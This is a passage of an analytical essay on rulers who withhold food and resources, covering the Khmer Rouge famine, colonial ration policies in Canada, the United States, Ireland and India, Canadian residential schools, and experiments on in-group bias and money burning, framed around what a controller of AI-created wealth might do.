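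Taliban officials disagree about the bans and about whether Islam requires them. In January 2025 the deputy foreign minister, Mohammad Abbas Stanikzai, said in a speech that restricting women's education was not in line with Islamic law. The Taliban's spokesman said the movement was united, but three months later three more officials told NBC News that senior figures were still arguing for the restrictions to be lifted. The men on both sides fought for the same Emirate and accept the same scriptures. If the cabinet had made the decision, the girls would probably have gone back to school in March 2022.

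## The Khmer Rouge's denial of food, medicine and money

The Khmer Rouge, the communists who ruled Cambodia from April 1975 to January 1979, withheld food from the people who grew it. Unlike the Taliban, who withhold something their government can do without, they needed those people's harvests for nearly everything they planned to build. Probably close to two million Cambodians died, about a fifth of the population.

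The Khmer Rouge banned things they could have allowed at no expense, such as catching fish or growing vegetables behind the house. These bans are better evidence of their motive than the scale of the hunger, because civil war had wrecked the country before they took power and local officials lied to them about harvests.

### A country without towns or money

Pol Pot led the Khmer Rouge, formally the Communist Party of Kampuchea. His colleagues Nuon Chea and Khieu Samphan later stood trial before the Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia (ECCC), a tribunal that Cambodia and the United Nations set up. According to the ECCC's *Summary of Judgement in Case 002/02* (2018), the leaders shared a plan to carry out a rapid socialist revolution and turn the population into a uniform, atheist society of worker-peasants.

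The Khmer Rouge also wanted Cambodia to be self-sufficient. In the 1950s, Khieu Samphan wrote a doctoral thesis in Paris arguing that the country could leave feudalism behind only by cutting itself off from the world economy, according to the New York Review of Books.

The Khmer Rouge captured Phnom Penh on 17 April 1975 and began marching its people into the countryside the same day. They emptied the other towns too. The war had cut the capital off from the farms and left it dependent on rice flown in by the Americans, so party leaders were partly right when they later said it had no food. But the party expelled the foreign relief organisations at the same time as it evacuated the city. DeFalco (2023), in *Justice and Starvation in Cambodia*, accepts that the exact motives are unclear, but thinks the evacuation was part of a plan to remake Cambodia as a farming society.

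About a month later, the leaders told a large meeting in Phnom Penh that they would abolish money, organise everyone into cooperatives and have people eat together. Without money or markets, nobody could legally buy food to make up for a poor ration, so people bartered in secret. The historian Scott Pribble describes starving people in labour camps throughout the country swapping luxuries for food and medicine. DeFalco tells of Sung Phareth, who was 11 in 1975 and whose aunt traded the last of the family's hidden gold for three cans of rice.

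The party ranked people by where they had been living when it won the war. "Base people" came from rural areas it already controlled. "New people" came from areas the old government still held, and many of them were peasants who had fled to the towns to escape the fighting. In its slogans, the party called new people "prisoners of war" and parasites.

By early 1977 people all over the country had to eat in communal kitchens. In Phareth's village, officials searched the houses every three days for rice, cooking pots and anything else that suggested private property. The party also banned private gardens and foraging, because it held that wild food, like everything else, belonged to the revolution. The ban deprived Cambodians of the fishing and gathering they had traditionally relied on to survive bad harvests.

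Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge was close to the case of a controller who owns everything, except that the party also forbade people from taking the little they could still have found for themselves.

### Where the rice went

In the 1960s Cambodian farmers harvested between 1.0 and 1.4 tonnes of rice per hectare, the lowest yields in Asia, according to *The Post-Conflict Reconstruction of Cambodia's Rice Economy*. In 1976 the Khmer Rouge demanded three tonnes per hectare, even though there were too few oxen, there was hardly any fertiliser, and many of the people working the fields were townspeople who had never farmed.

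The leaders meant to pay for everything else by exporting rice. In a draft plan for 1977 to 1980, they expected to harvest 26.7 million tonnes and export nearly 7 million for $1.39 billion. They never formally issued the plan, but they set quotas as if every hectare would yield three tonnes. The quotas were fixed amounts rather than shares of the actual harvest, so a bad year could leave villages with nothing.

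Suppose a cooperative has 100 hectares and the state wants a quarter of the expected 300 tonnes, or 75 tonnes. If the land yields 1.2 tonnes per hectare, the cooperative harvests 120 tonnes and has 45 left to live on, instead of the 225 the planners would have expected.

Officials who missed the target risked arrest and execution, while districts that reported reaching it won a red flag. So officials reported harvests that didn't exist, handed over rice to match the reports, and fed people on what remained. The leadership kept careful track of the rice it received from each zone but had no system for checking what people ate.

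Officially, everyone was entitled to about 0.85 kilograms of rice a day, well above the 0.6 kilograms the average Cambodian ate before the war. Survivors typically remember getting two small ladles of watery gruel. How much people got depended on their rank and their work. Phareth's unit ate relatively well because it was building a dam the party considered important, though she was still always hungry. Her two little sisters, left at home with a grandmother too weak to look after them, ate dirt and died. The local officials had their own chef. New people generally got the worst rations, housing and jobs.

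The Khmer Rouge also used food to discipline workers. The ECCC found that overseers at the Trapeang Thma dam in the northwest threatened to cut the rations of workers who didn't finish their assignments or who behaved in ways the party disapproved of. This condition was especially harsh because workers who lost part of their ration became less able to earn it back.

The party almost certainly exported rice during the famine, though no surviving party document gives a total. In January 1977 Phnom Penh radio announced that the government was preparing 150,000 tonnes for sale abroad. Ros Suoy, who worked at two state warehouses, told the tribunal that they sent salt and cement to other parts of the country but never rice.

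Actual sales probably fell far short of the plan, which required nearly $350 million a year from rice alone. *Kampuchea-China Economic Relations as Indicated by Official Democratic Kampuchea Records* (Heder and Pheana, 2026) reproduces Chinese figures showing that Cambodia sold China, its main trading partner, $12.3 million of goods in 1977. If all of it was rice sold at the planned price, it came to about 62,000 tonnes. At half a kilogram per person a day, that would have fed the whole population for only about 17 days, so exports to China can't explain the famine. But it would have fed 340,000 of the hungriest people for a year. Total rice exports could have been lower, because China bought other things, or higher, because the party also sold rice elsewhere.

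### Medicine and foreign aid

The party executed many of Cambodia's experienced doctors, and others hid their training to stay alive. Teenage girls with at most three months' instruction ran most of the hospitals. They handed out pellets of roots and bark that patients called "rabbit droppings", and sometimes injected people with coconut juice through dirty needles. Officials often accused the sick of pretending, and one slogan called for wiping out people who imagined they were ill.

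The leaders imported modern medicine, so they didn't think it was harmful. DeFalco found records of drugs from China, North Korea and Hong Kong, but no reports of ordinary people receiving any. The drugs seem to have gone to party members and perhaps to soldiers. *Indochina*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, adds that the regime accepted some foreign medicines and pesticides because, as Pol Pot admitted, malaria afflicted more than 80% of the workforce.

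Importing enough drugs for seven million people would have cost a poor government a lot. But Phareth's grandmother already had a hidden stock of medicine from before the revolution, which was keeping her alive. Officials found it and took it, along with the family's only cooking pot. She died soon afterwards, having refused the rice the aunt had bought with the gold.

The regime also applied self-reliance selectively. The former commerce minister, Van Rith, recalled in 2003 that Pol Pot had turned down Mao's offer of rice and asked only for two million hoes. The regime accepted some Chinese rice in 1975 and 1976, although DeFalco thinks it was probably for seed. Over the period, China sent Cambodia $186 million of goods, some of which may have been gifts, and received $45 million in return. Most of what came from abroad was weapons and machinery. Heder and Pheana point out that the party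 hid the extent of this dependence from the public and even from most of its members.

Relief organisations would have paid for the food they brought, so the Khmer Rouge saved no money by refusing it. The party may have benefited from keeping foreigners out, since its leaders constantly suspected spying and aid workers would have told the world what they saw. But that doesn't explain why the leaders turned down so much food from China, which already had advisers in the country. National pride and a belief that hardship would make people self-sufficient explain that refusal better.

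### How many died

Cambodia held no census between 1962 and 1998, so every estimate of the death toll depends on reconstructing the population before and after the regime. Kiernan (2003), in *The Demography of Genocide in Southeast Asia*, starts with about 7.89 million people in April 1975 and assumes the population would have grown naturally by 1% a year, to 8.21 million in January 1979. Demographers working from a 1980 government count put the actual population at 6.36 million, so about 1.85 million people were missing. The 1% is a guess, and without it this figure would be about 320,000 lower. Kiernan's separate estimates for each ethnic and regional group add up to 1.67 million.

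Kiernan's book *The Pol Pot Regime* estimates that about 29% of new people died, compared with 16% of base people. The gap is consistent with the slogans, but many base people also died, even though the party claimed to be governing for them.

In *The boundaries of genocide*, Heuveline (2015) estimates the death toll and its uncertainty. He projects the population forward from the 1962 census and backward from the 1998 census, and treats the deaths needed to close the gap as the toll. Nobody knows the true rates of birth, death and migration, so he gives each of 47 quantities a range of plausible values and runs the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn at random. The median result is 1.9 million excess deaths, and 95% of the results fall between 1.2 and 2.8 million.

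Heuveline also estimates how many of these people died violently. Hunger and disease kill in a fairly regular pattern by age and sex, so he attributes the deaths that don't fit this pattern, mostly those of men, to violence. This gives about 1.1 million violent deaths and leaves about 800,000 from hunger, disease and overwork. He deliberately uses the highest plausible figure for nonviolent deaths, so he may be undercounting violent ones.

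The tribunal's demographers, Ewa Tabeau and They Kheam, similarly estimated 1.75 to 2.2 million deaths, of which 800,000 to 1.3 million were violent (O'Toole, 2010, *KRT releases demographic survey results*). Much lower and much higher totals are hard to defend. The historian Michael Vickery arrived at about 740,000 from rough population totals, and the government that replaced the Khmer Rouge claimed 3.3 million without removing duplicate reports of the same person by several relatives. Fewer than 1% of Heuveline's simulations came out below one million, and fewer than 1% above three million.

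Deaths from violence and deprivation are also harder to separate than these figures suggest. If a guard beat someone to death for stealing rice, the death counts as violent, but hunger and the food rules contributed greatly to it.

### Race, doctrine and peasant anger

In *The Pol Pot Regime*, Kiernan argues that the leaders cared more about race than class and fought to bring the whole country under central control. The treatment of minorities supports his argument. He estimates that 36% of the Cham, a Muslim minority, died, about twice the rate among ethnic Khmer. The ECCC found that the regime committed genocide against both the Cham and the ethnic Vietnamese. Cadres made Cham eat pork, and at one security centre in 1978, officials identified the Cham prisoners, killed them and spared the others.

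Vickery thought far fewer Cham had died, perhaps 11,000 out of 191,000. He and Kiernan disagree mostly about how many there were to begin with. Prewar governments repeated a 1936 count for about twenty years without allowing for population growth. Kiernan instead uses a 1955 electoral roll to estimate about 250,000 for 1975. His method seems better.

Racial hostility explains the hunger less well. Most of the dead were ethnic Khmer, whom the party glorified, and the bans on gardens and private cooking applied to them too.

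The historian David Chandler puts more weight on the revolutionary doctrine in the leaders' own plans and speeches. He describes their outlook as a "volatile mixture of hubris, paranoia, and wishful thinking." In 1976 Pol Pot told party members that their revolution was already four to ten years ahead of those in China, Korea and Vietnam, and that tripling the harvest would be easier than fighting the Americans had been. These remarks come from private party documents, so he had little reason to exaggerate for foreigners. Chandler and Kiernan translated many such documents together, and agree there is no sign that the leaders ever considered doing things differently.

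Vickery's *Cambodia 1975–1982* (1984) presents the revolution as much closer to a peasant uprising. In his account, poor farmers hated the towns, and the leaders followed that anger as much as they directed it. Vickery also stressed that conditions differed greatly between regions and that the party had inherited a ruined economy. He was right about the economy. By one official measure, the rice crop had fallen 84% between 1970 and 1975, and American bombing had killed many of the oxen and buffalo that farmers needed for ploughing.

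Conditions differed between regions, but the differences don't show that the centre was weak. The Eastern Zone had better rations and fewer executions under its secretary, Sao Phim. The leadership distrusted him and purged his zone, and he shot himself in June 1978 when it sent men to arrest him. In the northwest, officials complained that they couldn't meet their quotas without tractors, and the party purged them as well. Anger at townspeople doesn't explain why peasants also had to give up their cooking pots. The National Academies' *Forced Migration and Mortality* (2001) notes that food was scarce for all civilians as early as 1976.

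Chandler's explanation therefore seems to account best for the denial of food, although Kiernan's is needed to explain the killing of minorities, and peasant resentment probably made life harder for the new people. The tribunal's judges also emphasised doctrine. They found that the party regarded the cooperatives and worksites as its main instrument of class struggle, and that it committed murder, enslavement and political persecution there. The indictment also charged extermination at these sites, but the judges did not include it in their findings about them. On appeal, the higher court upheld Khieu Samphan's genocide conviction and life sentence (Ciorciari 2022).

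### What the party could have allowed

No government could have restored the prewar harvest in 1975, and some hunger that year was unavoidable. Floods and then drought damaged the 1977 crop, but Thailand, Laos, Vietnam and Burma also had poor harvests that year and none had a famine.

False reports may explain part of the leaders' behaviour. Philip Short, a biographer of Pol Pot, told the tribunal that they didn't set out to control people by starving them. He thought they had failed to supervise local officials, who cut rations to meet the demand for rice. When the party met at the end of 1976, its leaders believed they had a surplus of 247,000 tonnes. But the main speaker at the meeting, probably Pol Pot, admitted that three-quarters of the country had failed to feed its people adequately, and concluded that officials needed to follow the party's policies more strictly.

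Party leaders took other warnings as evidence of enemy activity. In mid-1976 Ieng Thirith, the minister for social affairs, visited the northwest and found sick and homeless people working in the open fields. She concluded that enemy agents must have infiltrated the party. The new head of the North Zone told Pol Pot's circle that people were complaining of starvation, but he listed the complaints as enemy activity. The party was largely responsible for its own ignorance because it killed so many people for reporting failure. Khieu Samphan acknowledged in 1987 that he had known of 20,000 deaths from food shortages, according to the International Crimes Database's *Case 002/02*.

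Neither poverty nor bad information explains the bans on foraging, gardens and family cooking. The regime could have lifted them at no cost, and it needed militias and house searches to enforce them. The bans also weakened the workers it relied on for the rice harvest. Pol Pot noticed in August 1976 that people in some regions had become tired. A ruler who only wanted as much rice as possible would have let them fish in the evenings.

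The party did gain from the bans. People who depend on a communal kitchen find it harder to run away or rebel, which was surely part of the attraction, and Pol Pot hoped to turn the fish into fertiliser. But the leaders could have let trusted base people keep their gardens if they had cared only about control. Hu Nim, the propaganda minister, reportedly suggested bringing back money to give farmers a reason to grow more. Leaders concerned only with output could have listened to him, but they had him arrested and killed.

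The draft plan promised everyone a daily dessert by 1979, so the leaders did not think the whole population deserved to go hungry, though many officials clearly thought new people did. The leaders objected to people feeding themselves because they believed the revolution had to destroy private life. More money might have reduced the hunger, since a richer party could have bought its machinery without taking the villages' rice, but it would not have given the leaders a reason to return the cooking pots.

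After the Vietnamese army drove the Khmer Rouge out in January 1979, many Cambodians left the cooperatives and walked home, and farmers planted what they could. By one estimate, that year's rice crop was about 80% below the prewar level. Foreign newspapers predicted mass starvation. Some international food aid arrived, but the new government gave most of it to its own workers and the towns. The predicted mass starvation did not happen, and conditions improved quickly despite the poor harvest, as people could again fish, forage and cook for themselves.

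## Colonial governments that made food depend on obedience

The Khmer Rouge took away people's means of feeding themselves. Nineteenth-century colonial governments more often gave hungry people food on conditions, and hungry people will accept almost any condition. Some officials wanted land or lower spending, while others wanted to turn hunters into farmers or smallholders into wage labourers. Many had several of these aims at once, so their motives have to be assessed case by case.

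### Rations on the Canadian plains

The Plains Cree lived mainly by hunting buffalo, which disappeared from the Canadian prairies in 1879. By then, many Cree bands had "taken treaty", ceding land to Canada in return for reserves, $5 a year per person and help with starting to farm. Treaty 6, signed in 1876, also guaranteed food aid in a famine.

Drawing on officials' letters, Tobias (1983) reports in *Canada's Subjugation of the Plains Cree, 1879-1885* that Edgar Dewdney, the new Indian commissioner, announced in autumn 1879 that only people who had taken treaty would get rations. Everyone except the sick, the old and orphans also had to work for their rations. Dewdney offered to recognise any man with 100 followers as a chief, expecting starving people to desert the leaders who refused to take treaty. Big Bear, one of those leaders, lost almost half of his following this way.

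Big Bear and two other chiefs wanted neighbouring reserves in the Cypress Hills, where the Cree could have largely governed themselves. Officials agreed to reserves there in 1880, then changed their minds when they saw how many people would gather. In spring 1882 Dewdney stopped rations in the hills and offered food only farther north, knowing that this broke the treaties. The head of the Mounted Police fed the Cree anyway that year, because he feared they would harass railway crews for food and start a war. Ottawa had him close the fort in 1883, and the Cree went north.

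Daschuk's *Clearing the Plains* (2013) brought this history to a wide audience. He called the resulting loss of life a "state-sponsored attack on indigenous communities" (quoted in Active History's *An Unsettling Prairie History*, 2013). Hunger also made disease worse. *Treaties and Tuberculosis* (Daschuk, Hackett and MacNeil, 2006) describes how tuberculosis, fairly rare on the plains in the early 1870s, became the main cause of death among First Nations people about a decade later.

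Tobias thinks the government mainly wanted control. Dewdney's use of rations supports him, because Dewdney gave the Cree more food when that helped keep the peace, which he would not have done if he objected to their having it. After a riot in 1880, he ordered officials to feed everyone who asked, whether or not they were under treaty. In 1883 he threatened to cut off anyone who attended a council of chiefs. Ottawa then reduced rations to save money, and hungry people broke into storehouses. In February 1884, according to the University of Saskatchewan, Yellow Calf and about 25 other men demanded flour and bacon for their starving families. Officials gave in and restored the previous year's rations. Later that year Dewdney increased rations and hired more staff to watch the reserves.

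### What the rations cost Canada

Food for the plains was a noticeable expense for Canada's small government. Martin's *The Department of Indian Affairs in the Dominion of Canada budget, 1882* calculates that Indian Affairs took 5.48% of net federal spending that year. Emergency food in Manitoba and the North-West Territories cost $563,151, up from $48,589 in 1878. This was about 2.6% of net spending, or $15.20 for each First Nations person in the region.

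Martin thinks this average hides a more generous response where the crisis was worst. He estimates that in the area of Treaty 7, in what is now southern Alberta, the government spent about $46 a head over nine months. At that rate, food for a family of five would have cost the government roughly $300 a year, about what an unskilled labourer earned. But what the government paid for food is a poor guide to how much anyone ate. Canada could have fed people properly, since it ended the same year with a budget surplus of $6.3 million, about eleven times what it spent on emergency food.

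John A. Macdonald, who was both prime minister and minister for Indian Affairs, boasted to Parliament that officials would refuse food "until the Indians were on the verge of starvation, to reduce the expense" (Hassmann, 2014). The Liberal opposition was accusing him of extravagance, which probably encouraged the boast. Still, if he expected it to win votes, he had a low opinion of the people who were starving and probably knew that his voters did too.

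One Liberal MP, Malcolm Cameron, attacked Macdonald from the other side, alleging "a policy of submission shaped by a policy of starvation." Martin, in *M.C. Cameron's indictment of Canada's Department of Indian Affairs, 1885-1891*, warns that Cameron repeated rumours and quoted carelessly. Cameron cited one settler's charge of corruption after the settler had withdrawn it, though perhaps under official pressure. Martin's warning weakens the stories of fraud more than the charge of coercion, for which Dewdney's letters are much better evidence than Cameron's speeches.

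Officials had motives besides thrift and the wish for control. *Race, Tuberculosis, and the Qu'Appelle BCG Vaccine Trial* reports that they feared aid would "pauperize" people, meaning that it would destroy their initiative. Agents therefore withheld bacon and flour from people until they had worked. People weak from hunger couldn't do much work, so the government gained little from the rule. *Indian Fall* recounts a December 1882 speech in which Big Bear asked officials to feed his people until they had recovered and to talk about labour afterwards.

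Daschuk, in *When Canada used hunger to clear the West*, adds that officials on the reserves held food back for so long that much of it rotted. Careless storekeeping may account for some of this. But by then the people had already moved to the reserves and the government had already paid for the food, so a wish to clear land or save money doesn't explain the waste well. Officials' fear of making people dependent explains it better, and their indifference to people they regarded as inferior contributed.

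### American rations in exchange for land and schooling

The United States used rations to take the Black Hills from the Lakota, the western branch of the Sioux. An 1868 treaty had reserved the hills for the Sioux and required three-quarters of their adult men to sign before they gave up any land. In 1874, an army expedition under George Custer found gold there. Clow's *The Sioux Nation and Indian Territory* describes the speculators who were already pressing the government to open the area to settlers.

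In June 1876 the Sioux and their allies defeated and killed Custer at the Little Bighorn. On 15 August Congress ended funding for the Sioux's food unless they gave up the Black Hills, as JURIST's *US Congress passed "starve or sell" bill pressuring Sioux to give up* (2009) recounts. Commissioners arrived in September with an agreement already written. According to Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*, they told the Sioux that the government no longer owed them rations. Only 10% of the adult men signed, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980), but Congress made the agreement law the next year.

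Greed explains this policy about as well as it explains King Leopold's rule in the Congo. The government wanted the Lakota's land and offered food in exchange. Anger over Custer and contempt for the Sioux surely made it easier to break the treaty, but the policy did not require anyone in Congress to want the Lakota to go hungry. If the government had not wanted the gold, it would have had little reason to threaten them.

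A law of March 1893 is harder to explain by greed. It let the interior secretary withhold rations and clothing from Indian parents who didn't send their children to school. According to the text published by Justia, the government had to credit the value of food withheld under the school attendance rules to the tribe and hand it over once the tribe complied, so it could not keep the savings. The rules did not apply where there were too few schools, so the government had to pay for schools before it could withhold food.

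Officials may have expected to save money eventually, because people who farmed or worked for wages would need no rations. But they also sincerely wanted Indian children to speak English and live as white Americans did. John P. Williamson, an agent to the Dakota (the eastern Sioux), shared this goal but disliked the method. WFAE (2008) quotes his complaint that when officials took away a family's ration tickets, the children went hungry because their parents had disobeyed. He preferred to send the police to fetch the children. The power to withhold rations lasted for generations after the ration system ended, and it appears in the Office of Senator Rounds' *List of bills that would be repealed by RESPECT Act*.

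### The fear of dependence in Ireland

The officials who worried about "pauperizing" the Cree were repeating an idea from English poor relief. The reformers who rewrote England's poor law in 1834 held that a person on relief must be worse off than the lowest-paid independent labourer, or labourers would stop working and live at other people's expense. They relied on the workhouse to enforce this. Conditions inside were so unpleasant that officials took a person's willingness to enter as proof of need and didn't have to investigate each case. Modern work requirements for welfare rest partly on the same reasoning.

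The rule doesn't work in a famine. If the lowest wage buys too little food to live on, relief worse than the wage will kill people. If there are no jobs, harsh relief can't push anyone back to work. The rule would work no better in an economy where machines did nearly everything, since the lowest wage there might be close to zero.

About a million people died in the Irish famine of the late 1840s. In the summer of 1847, government soup kitchens fed about three million people a day and cost less than the public works they replaced. The government then closed them and made Irish ratepayers responsible for relief through the poor law. Able-bodied people could get food outside a workhouse mainly when the workhouse was full.

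The new law also denied relief to anyone occupying more than a quarter of an acre. A family with half an acre had to choose between eating now and keeping the land where they could grow next year's food. RTÉ describes the clause as a concession to landlords, many of whom wanted to replace smallholders with larger farms. The nationalist John Mitchel called it the cheapest and most efficient of the ejectment acts, according to Ask About Ireland's *Gregory Clause*.

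William Gregory, the landowner and MP who proposed the clause, is a villain in most modern histories, Walker notes in a reassessment of him. But Ask About Ireland quotes a defender who cited Gregory's kindness to his tenants and his proposal to help people emigrate. He may have meant well. Hansard's *House Of Commons* records that one MP moved to repeal the clause in March 1848, calling it "deeply injurious".

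Charles Trevelyan, the senior Treasury official in charge of relief, predicted in *The Irish Crisis* that later generations would trace "a salutary revolution in the habits of a nation" to the famine, and he credited God with bringing permanent good out of a passing evil. History Ireland's *The triumph of dogma* describes a related doctrine held by some free-trade liberals. They thought Ireland was potentially rich but was kept poor by restrictions on the use of its labour and land, and much less by a lack of capital. On this view, helping smallholders stay on their potato plots would only preserve the cause of their poverty.

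Landlords had a selfish reason to support the quarter-acre clause. The government in London saved money by leaving relief to Irish ratepayers, but the clause was an odd way to save money, because it took land from people who might have fed themselves after one good harvest. Unless they emigrated or died, they then needed relief for much longer. Ministers who accepted the clause needed some reason to think it would turn out well, and Trevelyan gave one in his essay.

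### The Temple wage in India

Richard Temple, a British official in India, applied a harsher version of the doctrine during the southern Indian famine of 1876–78, which killed more than five million people. During a famine in Bengal a few years earlier, he had imported large amounts of rice and kept deaths low. According to heltaher, a personal website, *The Economist* then complained that he had encouraged Indians to think the government had a duty to keep them alive, and officials in London objected to the money he had spent on saving "a lot of black fellows."

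In January 1877 the government of India sent Temple south. *Famine Campaign in Southern India* says the decision was made at a council in the viceroy's tent in Delhi. According to ThePrint, he was told to make sure the state did not spend too much on relief. He soon cut pay at the relief camps to a pound of grain and one anna, a small coin, for a man's full day of labour, and slightly less for women and working children. The Environment & Society Portal's *Government response* says Temple justified the cut by arguing that better pay might make people dependent.

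A pound of rice contains about 1,600 calories, and a man doing heavy labour needs roughly twice that. The wage also included an anna, which bought a little more food. Even so, a pound is about a quarter less rice than the average Cambodian ate each day before the civil war, and Cambodians ate fish with it.

Officials also used a distance test, which required people to leave home and work at a camp, often ten miles or more away. They expected that only the desperate would go. But people who waited until they were desperate were often too weak to walk that far, let alone break stones when they arrived, so the test excluded many of those who most needed help.

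Temple's superiors wanted to save money, and the fear of dependence gave them a respectable reason to do it. His change of course suggests that he was responding to them more than acting on a lifelong conviction about idleness. Other officials disagreed with him, including W. R. Cornish, a medical officer in Madras, who argued that the wage was too low to live on. The Madras government raised it again within months. *A Pound of Rice*, a June 1877 column in the Allahabad Pioneer, made fun of Cornish for blaming every problem on the wage cut.

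Racial contempt probably affected how many deaths officials were willing to accept, but it can't have been the source of the doctrine, because Englishmen first designed that doctrine for other Englishmen.

### Schools meant to end a culture

The Canadian government used residential schools, which provided food, clothing and lessons, to separate Indigenous children from their parents' way of life. Macdonald told Parliament that Canada's goal was "to do away with the tribal system", according to Thompson Rivers University's *Cultural Genocide*. Unlike the ration rules, the schools did not require children to change before receiving anything, because the schooling was meant to change them.

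The government paid for the schools, and churches ran most of them. About 150,000 children attended over some 130 years. Under regulations adopted in 1894, officials could send a child to one of these schools if they judged the parents unfit or unwilling to provide an education. In Manitoba and the North-West Territories, officials did not have to notify the parents first.

Canada set up the Truth and Reconciliation Commission after former pupils sued. The commission concluded that the policy was meant to make Indigenous peoples "cease to exist as distinct legal, social, cultural, religious and racial entities." VICE News reports that the commission called this cultural genocide.

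The Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada's *Canada's Residential Schools* (2015) identified 3,201 deaths of pupils, including some who died within a year of leaving. The schools had not recorded names for about a third of them. The count has since grown to 4,118, according to The Varsity's *Final report on missing Indigenous children sheds light on systemic erasure* (2024). The University of Alberta notes that Murray Sinclair, who chaired the commission, thought 6,000 was closer to the truth. Tuberculosis was a factor in nearly half of the deaths with a known cause.

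The death rates of 40% or more that some writers report are totals over many years and often include former pupils. At Old Sun's school in Alberta, 47% of all the children who had ever enrolled were dead by 1909, nineteen years after it opened. Of the 135 children, 27 (20%) died while still pupils. That comes to about 47 deaths per 1,000 pupils a year, nearly eleven times the rate among all Canadian children of school age.

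In 1941–45, pupils across the whole system were still dying at almost five times the general rate. Tuberculosis was also widespread on the reserves, so these comparisons don't show how many of the children would have lived if they had stayed at home. But the commission concluded that the schools' death rates were unnecessarily high, and largely blamed the government's determination to keep costs down.

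A government's unwillingness to spend money on Indigenous children could therefore explain the deaths, but not why it built the schools. According to *They Came for the Children*, when Macdonald found $44,000 to build the first three, he cut the rest of the department's budget by $140,000, and officials reduced already meagre rations. An indifferent government looking for savings would hardly have started a new kind of boarding school in the middle of a famine. Even if it hoped that educated children would cost less to support as adults, cheaper day schools on the reserves could have taught them to read and farm. Officials saw an extra advantage in boarding schools, which kept children away from their families.

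Death rates in the residential schools fell sharply in the late 1940s, when effective tuberculosis drugs became available. By then Canada was far richer than it had been under Macdonald and could easily have afforded to teach the children near their homes, but enrolment in the schools kept rising until 1956–57.

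## Punishment and hostility to other groups

Most of the colonial officials who let people go hungry could say, and often believed, that hunger would improve those people. Others want somebody to go without even though they don't expect it to improve that person. They may want their own group to stay ahead of another group, even if both end up poorer, or they may think wrongdoers ought to suffer, or they may enjoy somebody else's loss.

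Greater wealth can satisfy a controller who wants their own nation to be richer than its neighbour. They can give people in the neighbouring nation $10,000 each and their own people $100,000 each. But a larger lead won't satisfy a controller who wants the neighbours to suffer, or who enjoys seeing them go hungry.

### Giving up points to stay ahead

In well-known studies by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, boys at a holiday camp competed in two groups, one of which had to lose. Tajfel and Turner (1979) argue that people will favour their own group even without such a conflict. Their evidence comes largely from experiments that Henri Tajfel and his colleagues ran in Bristol around 1970.

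The first experiment involved 64 schoolboys aged 14 and 15, in batches of eight, according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*. The boys estimated numbers of dots, and the researchers told them they were being grouped by their scores but actually grouped them at random. Each boy then divided small sums of money between two other boys, knowing only their code numbers and which group each belonged to. He could never give money to himself.

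In the second series, the boys thought they were grouped by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. One of the tables they filled in offered 13 ways to reward a boy from their own group and a boy from the other. The first option gave 7 points to their own group and 1 to the other. Each later option added one point for their own group and two for the other, up to 19 and 25. A boy who wanted the most points for his own group would choose the last option. To get the biggest lead over the other group, he would have to choose the first, which gave his own group 12 fewer points.

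The boys often chose less generous options. Tajfel, Billig and Bundy report that the boys gave some weight to their own group's profit and no significant weight to the total for both groups. The clearest influence on their choices was the wish to make the difference between the groups as large as possible, even when that left their own group with less.

The sums were tiny, and many boys also tried to be fair. The boys also faced a choice that a rich controller would not, because the table had no option that gave their own side 100 points and the other side 25. With that option, if they cared about the size of the lead, they could have had it without taking anything from anyone. Wealth doesn't help when people want something others lack. For example, the lifespan treatment would no longer set a ruling group apart if everyone had it.

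People seem to tolerate having less than another individual more easily than having less than a member of another group. In *Profit maximization versus disadvantageous inequality*, Garcia notes that people usually prefer $600 for themselves and $800 for somebody else to $500 each, but suggests that this can change when they see the other person as a member of another group.

### Paying to destroy other people's money

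Tajfel's boys decided how much to give, whereas Zizzo and Oswald (2001) tested whether people would pay to take money away from others. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, 116 people, mostly students, played a game in groups of four at Warwick University. Players first won or lost money by betting. Two players in each group also got larger stakes and a gift of 500 doblons, the game's currency, worth £3. The researchers chose these two by alphabetical order of surname, and everyone knew this. After this stage, the favoured players had about £11 on average and the others about £6.

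Each player could then anonymously destroy, or "burn", the others' money by giving up some of their own. Nobody could gain money by doing so. Burning £1 cost 2, 5, 10 or 25 pence, depending on the session. Zizzo and Oswald had expected the highest price to stop most of the burning.

62.5% of players burned some money, and the average player lost nearly half their earnings. Raising the price from 2 to 10 pence had no clear effect on the amount burned. The average player burned about 940 doblons (£5.64) at prices up to 10 pence and about 525 (£3.15) at 25 pence, a fall of 44%. The share of players who burned anything did not depend on the price. Players still spent more on burning when the price was higher, about 15% of their earnings at the highest price.

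Many players seem to have been correcting an unfairness. Those who had received no gift burned other players' gifts almost doblon for doblon, but were less interested in destroying money won by betting. This is closer to a punitive motive than to simple envy, although the favoured players had done nothing wrong and had received their gifts because of their surnames.

A controller of AI wealth would be more like the favoured players, who also burned money. Richer players burned about as much as poorer ones. The favoured players targeted winnings from bets more than gifts, and Zizzo and Oswald think some of them expected to be burned and were retaliating in advance. A controller whom nobody can hurt would not have that motive. But Zizzo later ran a version in which only one randomly chosen player's decision took effect, so nobody had to think about what the others would do. The results were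 broadly similar, so fear of being burned is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### The joy of destruction

Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, tried to remove unfairness as a reason for destroying money. They paid 40 students at Tilburg University to evaluate magazine advertisements. The students were paired anonymously and kept the same partner for eight or ten rounds. Both had equal prospects of earning money, and after each round either could destroy up to 80 cents of the other's pay, at no cost or gain to themselves.

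In one version of the game, students could see exactly what their partner had done. They destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions, mostly in the early rounds and the last one. In the other version, the researchers also destroyed a random amount of everyone's money, so students usually couldn't tell how much of the loss their partner had caused. In this version, they destroyed money in 39.4% of decisions. Abbink and Sadrieh conclude that fear of retaliation, rather than kindness, kept destruction low when it was visible.

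The students' behaviour gives reason to doubt that secure power makes rulers kinder. Security removes one reason to hurt people, the fear that they will strike first, but it also removes the fear that they will strike back. The students' choices suggest that this second fear restrains people considerably.

Even so, the experiment is weak evidence of malice. Some students may have destroyed money because they expected their partner to do the same, and some may have been bored. Destroying money was also free, so the experiment can't show how much they would have paid to do it. *The moral costs of nastiness* (2009) reports a version in which players had to pay to destroy the other player's money. People still did it, and did it significantly more often when chance might have destroyed the money anyway. That possibility seems to have made them feel less guilty.

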